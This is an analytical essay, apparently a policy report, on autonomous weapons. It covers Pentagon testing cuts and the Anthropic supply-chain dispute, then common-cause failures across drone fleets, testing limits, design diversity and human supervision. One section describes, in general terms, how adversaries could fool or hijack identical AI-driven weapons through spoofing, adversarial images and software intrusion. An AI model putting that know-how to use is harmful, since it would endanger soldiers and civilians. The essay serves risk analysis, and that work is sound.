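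In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the Pentagon's independent office for overseeing operational testing, which Congress created in 1983, from 94 staff to about 46 and ended its use of contractors. He said the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. He did not cite a race with China as a reason. Primary Ignition reports that in October 2026 he asked officials to tell him "which rules can be signed away".

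Other orders, however, set safety requirements. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, that requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it.

This evidence shows that the Pentagon's leaders want speed and cite rivals as a reason, but not that any particular autonomous weapon reached soldiers with a fault the old procedures would have caught. Such a case might stay secret for years, and staff cuts can weaken tests without producing a dramatic example.

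ARI, an American advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, argues that Congress should act before armies come to depend on autonomous weapons. It proposes that a person should have at least five seconds to decide before one kills, with exceptions for urgent defence. That is a very low minimum, a quarter of the roughly 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly took to approve a name from the Lavender system.

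### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The January strategy also required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. This escalated a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The Pentagon was already using Claude, and ARI cites press reports that Claude was used in the American raid in Venezuela and in the war with Iran.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might one day be important for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk.

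Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use. They objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out, since elected leaders and the courts already set the limits. They also worried that commanders could not easily plan operations with a tool whose maker might restrict or alter it during a war.

When the talks failed in late February 2026, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of its products in defence work. Anthropic sued in March, and two courts have since ruled differently on designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's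 ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets. The dispute is more informative about competition between suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI said its terms kept people responsible for the use of force, so the agreement does not prove that safety standards fell. But other companies saw that a supplier could lose government business by insisting on a limit, and that a competitor was ready to replace it.

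### Whether armies avoid unreliable weapons

The main reply to the fear that an arms race will lower safety standards is that soldiers do not want weapons that might kill them. JBSA News reported that Kathleen Hicks, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, said in 2023 that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems". Kempkey and colleagues likewise think the effect of wartime pressure depends on how strongly armed forces prefer predictable systems.

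There is some evidence of this preference. After drone boats collided in tests off California in 2025, the Pentagon paused a contract for the software. Chinese military writers have also published concerns that AI systems are hard to test and trust.

But a military that wants a reliable weapon may not get one. American submarines entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that the Navy had hardly ever fired with a live warhead. It ran too deep, and often exploded early or not at all. Crews reported the failures, but the office that had designed the torpedo tended to blame the crews. The Navy did not correct all the main faults until late 1943. It had tested too little because each torpedo was expensive, but a government in a hurry could make the same mistake.

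Armies also accept unreliable weapons if they are cheap enough. Ukraine kept buying small attack drones even though most of them missed their targets, because the rest did so much damage. A drone that crashes in a field mostly wastes money, but attacking the wrong target is a different kind of failure, and soldiers may see it too rarely to complain. A drone that works properly on thousands of flights will seem reliable to its users, even if it later fires on a neutral aircraft.

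This reply is therefore strongest for common faults that harm the army's own side, and much weaker for faults that are rare, kill foreign civilians or start a fight at a border.

### Whether arms races cause wars

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. He found that 23 of the 28 disputes that took place during an arms race (82%) led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4%). This seemed to show that arms races lead to war.

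Diehl and other critics objected that Wallace had counted each world war as a separate war for every pair of countries that fought in it. Diehl repeated the work with a different method in 1983 and found that only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and that about three-quarters of the wars did not follow a mutual build-up.

Later research found that arms races were linked to war mainly among long-standing rivals, and Kempkey and colleagues note that the United States and China are such rivals. But rivals that expect a war have good reason to arm for it, so the expectation could cause both the arms race and the war. The American-Soviet arms race lasted about four decades and never led to a direct war between the two countries. Some build-ups may even prevent a war by convincing an aggressor that it would lose.

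Autonomous weapons add to the pressure to strike first if they help attackers more than defenders. Kempkey and colleagues think the war in Ukraine arguably suggests that they favour defenders, since cheap drones and constant surveillance have made large armoured assaults ruinous for the attacker. They conclude that military competition in AI will probably intensify, but that the added risk of war between great powers is uncertain and may be modest. Their caution is reasonable for deliberate war, but it is less reassuring about accidental war, which can start even if no one thinks attacking is wise.

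### Spread to smaller states and armed groups

Great powers rarely manage to keep a useful weapon to themselves. Azerbaijan used Israeli loitering munitions against Armenian forces in 2020. In Libya that year, forces allied with the government had the Turkish Kargu-2, a small attack drone. A UN panel reported in 2021 that the drone's makers had programmed it to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer has said that a person must approve its attacks.

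Russia and its partners are particularly active in sharing drone parts, labor and designs. According to Kempkey and colleagues, China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Iranian designs come back improved from the war in Ukraine, and some of the improvements then reach the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. American engineers have also copied an Iranian design, taking apart a captured Shahed attack drone and building their own version, called LUCAS.

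Smaller states could gain much from autonomy because they may lack trained pilots and secure communications. They may also have fewer engineers who can test the software they buy, and the seller may refuse to show them how it works, so they could field a weapon without knowing under what conditions it fails.

Armed groups have mostly adopted drones that people steer. In Mexico, Kempkey and colleagues count 5 drone attacks by cartels in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Ukrainian investigators have looked into reports that people linked to Latin American cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. The growth in Mexico began before those reports, so training in Ukraine cannot explain all of it. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that groups have so far taken human skill from war zones, not AI.

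Software that found targets by itself would replace some of that skill, and a group could copy it at almost no cost once someone had leaked or sold it. The group would still need explosives, parts and somewhere to launch from.

Groups that depend on local people for money, recruits and shelter have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing. Others set out to kill civilians, so they would have no reason to reject software that often mistakes a civilian for a soldier, though an army might reject it.

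## How one flaw can disable or misdirect many weapons at once

Weapons that run the same software share its faults. Scharre thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers across a battlefield would make exactly the same mistake, whereas thousands of copies of one program could. An army that replaced soldiers with weapons that make fewer mistakes on average might therefore still run a greater risk of disaster.

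Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several machines fail together for one reason. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which had 13 backup generators. In 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the generators started correctly. But they stood on low ground, and the tsunami that followed came over the plant's 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of them. Having so many generators protected the plant well against one breaking down but did little to protect it against a flood.

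### How a low average can hide a mass failure

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 autonomous weapons on every mission, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of attacking a wrong target. The army would average one wrong attack per mission. If the errors are independent, meaning that one weapon's error doesn't make another's more likely, ten or more wrong attacks would occur in only about one mission in 9 million.

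Now suppose that a tenth of each weapon's risk comes from a cause that strikes all of them, such as a bad software update. Each weapon still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of error, and the average is still one wrong attack per mission. But in one mission out of 10,000, all 1,000 weapons attack wrong targets. The chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 missions is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If each weapon has probability *p* of error on a mission, and a share *β* of that probability comes from a cause common to the whole fleet, then the whole fleet fails together with probability *β* × *p* on each mission.

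| Share of risk from a common cause (*β*) | Average wrong attacks per mission | All 1,000 fail together | Chance of this in 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Practically never | 0% |
| 1% | 1 | 1 mission in 100,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 1 | 1 mission in 10,000 | 10% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 mission in 2,000 | 39% |

Engineers who assess backup equipment such as pumps often assume that between 1% and 10% of failures will affect all the units at once. The share could be much higher for software, because wear makes pumps fail at different times and programs do not wear out.

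The army could not easily discover this share from experience. There is about a 90% chance that 1,000 missions would pass without the mass failure. If so, the army would record an average of 0.9 wrong attacks instead of one, and the fleet would look slightly safer than it was.

Soldiers might do worse on average. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each had a 2-in-1,000 chance of attacking a wrong target, and their errors were independent. They would average two wrong attacks per mission, twice as many as the weapons. A government that looked only at averages would choose the weapons, even though the soldiers would make ten or more wrong attacks in only about one mission in 22,000, and 1,000 at once practically never.

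The comparison makes soldiers seem more reliable than they are, because people also share causes of error. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs went where the crew had sent them, but the CIA had picked the wrong building, partly because its maps were out of date.

However, people sometimes notice a shared mistake before it does harm. Scharre describes an American crew in the same war who launched a guided weapon at what their headquarters said were the coordinates of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, what looked like a church steeple appeared in the picture from the weapon, and the crew steered the weapon into an empty field. The difference Scharre describes between people and machines is therefore large, but it is one of degree.

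### Aggregate damage potential

The probability of a mass failure is only half of the risk. The other half is aggregate damage potential, the harm that the whole fleet could do before anyone stopped it. A rough way to estimate it is

wrong attacks = weapons in use × attacks each can make before it stops.

A faulty weapon keeps attacking until it runs out of ammunition or someone stops it. Suppose 200 drones carry six missiles each, and a fault makes every drone fire one missile at a wrong target every ten minutes. If commanders notice and stop the drones after half an hour, each drone will have made three attacks, or 600 in total. If jamming prevents the commanders from reaching the drones, they will fire all 1,200 missiles.

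If 200 operators had to approve each attack and each operator stopped after one wrong attack, there would be at most 200 wrong attacks, and probably fewer once the operators warned each other. A fleet of 200 Harpies could also make at most 200 wrong attacks, because each Harpy can hit only one target.

These are upper limits, since a faulty drone still has to come across something it mistakes for a target. Only drones that have been launched count toward the total. The harm also depends on the warhead and on what the weapon attacks. Scharre considers a weapon that looks for people more dangerous to civilians than one that looks only for tanks or radars.

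A weapon that stops responding to commands can cause trouble without attacking anything. Scharre credits the UN researcher John Borrie with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog. If armed drones failed this way, their own side might have to keep out of the area, as if it were mined.

### Flaws in code

A flaw does no harm until something triggers it, so weapons that share a flaw fail together only if they all encounter the trigger at once. If they encounter it at different times, the army sees scattered failures and may correct the flaw before it affects most of its weapons.

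On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have defended the area never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the auditors of the US Congress, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

The computer counted the tenths of a second since its last restart. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert that count into seconds, which meant multiplying by one tenth. Binary numbers cannot express one tenth exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. It therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every tenth. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the error had grown to

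3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. The radar searched for it 687 metres from the right place and detected nothing, so the system did not confirm that a missile was coming.

Other Patriots had the same flaw, but it became serious only after about 20 hours without a restart. The Army had designed the system to move every few hours and did not expect such long runs. On 11 February it received Israeli data that showed a loss of accuracy after eight hours. It released corrected software five days later, but wartime transport was slow and the software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to GAO, the Army had warned crews about very long running times without saying how long was too long. A restart took at most 90 seconds and would have set the clock back to zero.

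The Patriots would not all have failed in the same minute, because each battery's clock started at a different time, but a fault tied to the calendar can make many systems fail at once. GPS, the American satellite navigation system, numbers its weeks in a cycle of 1,024 and then starts again from zero. When the count reset in April 2019, a wireless network that New York City used for public services went down for days.

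Location can also trigger a shared fault. In February 2007, F-22s, then the newest American fighters, left Hawaii for Japan on their first overseas deployment. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) reports that a fault crippled the navigation systems of six aircraft and hindered their communications as they crossed the International Date Line. Several pilots tried and failed to restart the system. The aircraft returned to Hawaii with the help of refuelling aircraft. Engineers found the fault within hours, and the Air Force began correcting it in roughly 87 jets.

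Accounts of this incident differ. Scharre writes that eight aircraft suffered a total computer failure, but he relies on a retired general's remarks on television. Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch* reports that a dozen aircraft were flying and six had faults. When FlightGlobal asked about the date line, the Air Force confirmed only a software problem in the navigation system. The Air Force's own article, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), does not mention the date line either. It is well established that the aircraft shared a navigation fault, but not that their computers failed completely. Either way, pilots were on board to fly the aircraft home.

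Such flaws are hard to avoid in large programs. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At those rates, the F-35, a newer American fighter with more than 20 million lines of code, would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would probably be harmless.

A small drone needs much less code, but many drones may share it. According to RTVI, Auterion's customers include at least seven armed forces, including those of the United States, Taiwan and several European countries. A flaw in Auterion's software could therefore affect several allies during the same war. The Pentagon has chosen 27 companies for its Swarm Forge programme, which should give it some variety in software, but different companies can build on the same free software, such as ArduPilot, the autopilot that Ukraine used in its attack on Russian bombers.

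Hardware had shared flaws long before software did. The Mark 14 torpedoes that American submarines took into the Second World War all ran too deep. But a factory needs months to build thousands of faulty torpedoes, and they vary a little. Copies of software are identical, and an update can carry a flaw to every weapon in minutes.

### Updates

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a small update to Windows computers that ran its software. The update made the software check 21 pieces of information, but another part of the program supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

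Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers kept crashing at startup before they could download a correction. Technicians had to repair a large number of them by hand.

Armies at war have good reason to want fast software updates, since the enemy keeps changing its jamming and camouflage. At Dhahran, soldiers died because an update took too long to arrive. But a network that lets an army correct every drone within an hour could also spread a fault to all of them just as quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty update did its damage because it arrived almost everywhere before anyone knew about the fault.

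Identical software makes faults easier to correct. Once engineers understand a fault, they can remove it from the whole fleet, as they did with the F-22s. An army cannot correct a bad habit in 1,000 soldiers nearly so easily. If faults cause small failures first, and engineers fix them each time, the fleet might do less harm over many years than soldiers would have done.

### Satellite links and position data

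Machines can also fail together when a service they all depend on fails, even if their own software is working. In August 2025 the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, failed worldwide. About two dozen boats drifted for almost an hour. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) describes the incident based on internal Navy documents.

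The network had already had problems in April that year, when the Navy tried to control several boats and flying drones at once and the connection could not carry enough data. The number of vehicles was part of the cause, so sending more would have made a failure more likely. The Navy's safety report also found problems with radios and network equipment from two other companies.

Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Jeans that Starlink is still worth the risk because it is cheap and available almost everywhere. A military could also build boats that keep operating when they lose the link, but nobody could order them to stop during an outage.

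Drone light shows provide better evidence about large numbers, because few armies have flown 1,000 coordinated drones. On 25 May 2026, a show over Sydney Harbour lost 89 drones. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) reports that the display used about 1,000 drones and that people have blamed radio interference. The operator, Skymagic, told LBC (2026) that "compromised positional accuracy" had led some drones to carry out failsafe landings. These drones could no longer determine their positions reliably and landed as designed, but many were above water.

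Australia's transport safety investigators planned to publish their findings in the last quarter of 2026, according to ATSB (2026), so these explanations are provisional.

An earlier show in Melbourne, in July 2023, went much worse. The pilot launched 500 drones into wind stronger than that drone model could handle. The drones drifted out of position and collided, the control computer lost contact with almost 400 of them, and 427 were lost. ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) found that the computer had displayed the wind speed all along, but the pilot did not know that it could. The software gave no warning when the wind passed the limit.

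Some drones survived both shows, so a common cause can affect only some of the machines, whereas the calculation above assumes that it affects all of them. Suppose it affected only 9% of the weapons, as in Sydney, and still accounted for a tenth of their total risk. Each failure would then cause about 90 wrong attacks instead of 1,000, but failures would be much more frequent, occurring in about one mission in 900. Over 1,000 missions, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 67%.

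### Chips

Every copy of a processor can carry the same design error. In 1994 a mathematician publicised one in Intel's Pentium. The table the chip used for division was missing five entries, so millions of computers gave slightly wrong answers to the same rare divisions. Intel took a charge of $475 million, mostly to replace the chips.

Armies increasingly rely on a few commercial products. Investigators found Nvidia's Jetson Orin in the wreckage of Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, and the NATO-backed drone software from Sweden ran on a computer from the same family. A design error in those chips could affect both sides of a war, though there is no well-documented public case of a chip design flaw misdirecting many weapons. The false missile warning of June 1980 came from a single broken chip rather than a design flaw.

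### Trained recognition models

A drone that looks for tanks usually relies on a neural network, a program that has learned from many example pictures instead of following rules a person wrote. If 1,000 drones carry the same network, they will all make the same mistake on the same picture.

Drones running the same network rarely see the same picture. If the network mistakes 1% of buses for missile launchers, drones over different towns will see different buses, and their errors will look unrelated. The danger comes when something changes what they all see, such as the first snowfall of the winter. If snow raised the error rate from 1% to 30%, 1,000 drones that each saw one bus would attack about 300 buses instead of 10.

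Developers can collect pictures of buses in snow, but they cannot anticipate every condition in which a system will be used. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, who argues that real battlefields will always vary more than the data used to build and test a system.

An army can reduce this risk by buying networks from several suppliers, but only to the extent that separately trained networks make different mistakes. Suppose two networks each misread 10% of pictures. If their errors were unrelated, both would misread only 1% of pictures. If they both misread the same 6% of pictures, the second network would be right about only four in ten of the pictures the first one misread.

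Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). They showed the same pictures, many of them distorted, to people and to image-recognition networks, and recorded which pictures each got wrong. The networks' mistakes were remarkably consistent with one another, whatever the networks' design. People's mistakes also overlapped with each other, so human judgement is less varied than Scharre's argument suggests. But people and networks got the same pictures wrong only slightly more often than chance would predict.

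Newer studies have also found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options and wrong answers picked at random, they would have agreed about 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

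None of these studies tested weapons, and a seeker that uses radar or infrared may have little in common with a network trained on internet photographs. But pictures of a new enemy vehicle are scarce, so competing suppliers might have to train on the same few hundred. It would be unwise to assume that systems from different suppliers will make errors independently.

### Loss of function and wrong action

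Nearly all these machines failed without attacking anything. Such a failure can still kill people, as it did at Dhahran. But the disaster Scharre worries about most requires weapons that keep operating but attack the wrong targets.

The closest case is a series of incidents in the Baltic states in the spring of 2026, when Ukrainian drones on their way to Russian oil ports strayed into NATO countries. According to C4ISRNET's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026), one exploded at a Latvian oil depot on 7 May, and a Romanian fighter shot down another over Estonia on 19 May. Associated Press' *Stray Ukrainian drones over Europe as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) adds that one hit the chimney of an Estonian power plant and that the tanks at the Latvian depot were empty. The incursions hurt nobody that spring, but Latvia's defence minister and prime minister resigned.

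The drones all depended on satellite navigation. Russia broadcasts counterfeit signals that are stronger than the real ones, a technique called spoofing. A receiver that accepts them calculates a false position, and the drone then corrects its course in the wrong direction. Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025. Their signals reach up to 450 km.

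C4ISRNET quotes Ukraine's foreign minister as saying that Russia diverted the drones deliberately, and Latvia's foreign minister told PBS that Russian electronic warfare misdirects them. Russia denies steering them. Russia may have chosen where the drones went, or it may only have knocked them off course without controlling where they ended up.

Here a shared cause made weapons act wrongly. The armed drones kept flying, and some hit things that nobody in Ukraine had meant to attack. But they strayed over several months rather than all at once. As far as is known, people had entered the positions they were flying to, so they were not autonomous weapons in the sense used here.

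| Case | What the machines shared | Extent | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Clock error in code | One battery, 28 people killed | Loss of function |
| F-22, 2007 | Navigation code | Six aircraft in most accounts | Loss of function |
| Melbourne show, 2023 | Low tolerance of wind | 427 of 500 drones | Loss of function |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | About 8.5 million computers | Loss of function |
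| Starlink, 2025 | Satellite link | About two dozen boats | Loss of function |
| Sydney show, 2026 | Probably radio or position signals | 89 of about 1,000 drones | Loss of function |
| Baltic states, 2026 | Satellite navigation | Several drones over months | Wrong action |

There is no public record of many autonomous weapons attacking the wrong targets at once. American Patriot missile systems shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but the attacks were more than a week apart, and crews could intervene after each one.

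Loss of function is more common than a wrong attack, plausibly because most faults produce nonsense, and a machine that gets nonsense tends to crash or stop. A wrong attack needs the motor, steering and warhead to work properly while one decision is wrong. Designers also program machines to stop when they detect a problem, as Skymagic's drones did. A recognition error is the troubling exception, because everything else works and the weapon cannot detect its mistake. Scharre notes that the Patriot could not detect that it had shot down a friendly aircraft.

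The lack of a case is also weak evidence of safety, because armies have hardly begun to use such weapons against anything but incoming missiles and radars. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back* cites an expert who called the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026, which involved one drone, the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting killing civilians. In the earlier example, the whole fleet failed in one mission out of 10,000. An army would need about 30,000 missions by the full fleet without a mass failure to make even that rate look unlikely.

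Some failures might also go unnoticed. The quadcopters that Ukraine reportedly released in 2024 sent back no video, so if several had attacked the wrong people, their operators might have learned of it only from other drones, or not at all.

### Why an enemy who finds one flaw has found it in the whole fleet

The calculations so far assume that chance triggers the flaw. That is reasonable for a nuclear power plant, which has no opponent studying its valves. In war, an army's opponents are looking for the trigger, because they have every reason to study its weapons.

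They also have plenty of drones to study, because small drones crash or miss constantly and either side can collect them. Ukrainian investigators, for example, could read the code on the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia. An enemy with a working copy could privately test ways of deceiving it as often as necessary. Whatever fooled the captured drone would probably fool every other drone with the same software.

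When an army buys more copies of its best drone, it also gives its enemy more reason to look for flaws in that drone. A year of research that reveals how to deceive 100,000 identical drones may be more useful than a new weapon, while a year spent learning to deceive one soldier achieves very little.

Neural networks can also fail in ways that make no sense to a person. Scharre describes a study in which networks identified images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. An enemy might discover such a pattern long before the drone's owner thought to look for it. Using several networks may not solve this. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a picture altered to fool one network often fooled another trained on different examples.

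Besides deceiving a weapon, an enemy might break into its software. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* compares what the intruder could then do with different aircraft. A flaw might ground a fighter, but its pilot would make it hard for anyone else to take control. The intruder would have to reproduce a remotely piloted drone's controls and fly it. An autonomous weapon would need only a change to its general instructions, which it would then carry out itself. Scharre points out that soldiers who heard an order to attack their own side would probably dismiss it as a clumsy trick. A weapon would not reject such an order unless someone had programmed a check for it.

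An enemy would still face serious obstacles. A drone with no radio link is hard to break into from a distance, though a painted pattern or a false satellite signal could deceive its sensors. Making a weapon attack a chosen target is also much harder than making it miss. Even in the Baltic, it is unclear whether Russia could send a drone to a particular building.

Ukraine has responded to spoofing by building drones that filter out false signals and can hold a course with cameras and motion sensors. This removes one shared dependence but may create another. Drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, as Russia's V2U does, could all go astray if the pictures were out of date or an enemy learned how to confuse the comparison.

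An enemy who exploits a flaw also reveals it. Once drones begin to behave strangely, their owner can investigate and send a correction to all of them, so the enemy may get only one good opportunity. The enemy therefore has a reason to keep the discovery secret and wait. The best moment would be the start of a major battle, when the owner has the most drones in the air and the least time to find out what has gone wrong.

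## Whether testing, varied designs and human supervision can contain a shared flaw

Larry Lewis's confidence in military procedure depends on people finding a shared flaw before they release the weapons, or stopping the weapons soon after the flaw appears. Armies can test the software, buy several designs and assign people to watch the weapons. These measures help, though often less than one might expect.

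### Testing

Suppose a weapon has an unknown chance *p* of attacking a wrong target on each mission. The chance that it completes *n* trials in a row without a wrong attack is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *n* × *p* reaches about 3, that chance falls to 5%. Testers who have seen *n* clean trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that

*p* < 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day |
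|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years |

One wrong attack during the trials would raise the last requirement to about 474,000. If engineers then corrected the software, they would strictly have to start again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different program. They can often argue, usually correctly, that a small change leaves most of the evidence valid, but small changes can also cause widespread failures, as the CrowdStrike update did when it crashed millions of computers in 2024. An army that sent its drones new software every month could never complete the trials required in even the third row of the table.

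A shared flaw is harder still to rule out. If 1,000 drones fly together in one exercise, they all have the same weather, date and satellite signals, so a flaw triggered by such conditions has only one chance to appear. An army could complete 300,000 clean flights in 300 such exercises and still know only that a mass failure happens in fewer than 1 exercise in 100. Even that limit applies to a war only if the exercises resemble one, including an enemy who tries to deceive the drones.

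Good testers, however, deliberately look for situations that could cause failures. For example, simulating a flight across the International Date Line would probably have exposed the fault that reportedly crippled the F-22s in 2007. Targeted tests can find many more flaws than the same number of ordinary flights, but they don't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows what share of the dangerous situations the testers have thought of.

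Engineers can also prove some properties of a program mathematically. In a project run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, they rewrote key software for an uncrewed helicopter and proved that parts of it met their specification. Hackers who started with access to one of the helicopter's computers could not take over the flight controls. A proof could also cover a rule such as "never fire outside this area". Proofs are far less useful for software that recognises tanks, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a tank looks like.

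#### The Navy's drone boats

Failed tests can also be informative, as two US Navy accidents in mid-2025 were. In the later one, off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another drone boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. TRT World, which carried the Reuters report on the accidents, names the builders as the competing companies Saronic and BlackSea.

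Some weeks earlier, a support boat had been towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had together caused both accidents, and that communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment, so this explanation rests on a single anonymous source. L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the vessels in the programme, said it stood behind the product's safety.

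If the source is right, testing each company's product alone might have missed the problem, because it lay in how the products worked together. The trials revealed it before a war, and nobody was seriously hurt. But they involved only a few boats, and the worldwide Starlink failure that August, which left about two dozen boats drifting, was unrelated to either accident.

Repeating every test for every buyer would waste time, and Pete Hegseth has tried to stop this for weapons that defend against drones. In a memo of 28 September 2026, he told the armed services not to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That is sensible if somebody can tell which changes are material, but people can misjudge this, as the engineers who sent out the CrowdStrike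 update presumably did.

### Varied designs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that teams writing the same program separately will make different mistakes. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

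Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated inputs. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, gave the right answer at least 99.9% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed. Some inputs were harder than others, and the programmers made different mistakes on them.

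Based on the published counts, a weapon that carried three of these programs and followed their majority vote would fail, on average, about 19 times less often than a weapon with one program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have failed more than 600 times less often.

Critics objected that students working without professional standards were a poor test of the method. The experiment does not show that variety is useless, since a 19-fold improvement is large. Airbus uses different processors and separately written software in its airliners' flight controls. The benefit could be smaller for trained recognition networks, whose errors often overlap, than for programs written by people.

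An army can also mix designs across a fleet, with one program in each weapon. In the earlier example, a common cause made all 1,000 weapons attack wrong targets in 1 mission out of 10,000. Suppose the army replaces them with four unrelated designs, 250 weapons of each, and every design has that same risk. One of the four groups would then fail in about 1 mission out of 2,500. The average number of wrong attacks would not change, but the failures would be smaller and more frequent, and all 1,000 weapons would almost never fail together.

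Real designs are never completely unrelated, because they may share a chip, a satellite signal or a set of training images. If a tenth of each design's common-cause risk came from something all four shared, the whole fleet would fail in about 1 mission out of 100,000, which is still a tenth of the rate with a single design.

Using several designs would cost the army more. Each design needs its own spare parts, repair manuals and trained operators, and a soldier who moved to another unit might have to learn a different weapon. Shorter production runs make each weapon more expensive. Testing would also cost more, because four designs would need a total of 1.2 million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for each.

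Pentagon policy currently leans toward shared software rather than varied designs. Guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 makes reuse of existing software the default, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The guidance also requires a person to review any safety-critical change that an AI system has written. Reused code has had more users to find its faults, but any fault they missed will be in more weapons.

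### Human supervision

#### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a radar-seeking missile, and the Tornado had not answered the radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

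The British inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot's rules for recognising such missiles were too broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery also lacked communications equipment that could have given its crew a wider picture of the sky. The person who approved the shot got nearly all their information from the machine.

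Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down the US Navy F/A-18 jet that Lewis describes. Lewis writes that the operator approved the shot. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered only that the launchers be made ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. In both accounts, a person was in a position to prevent the attack.

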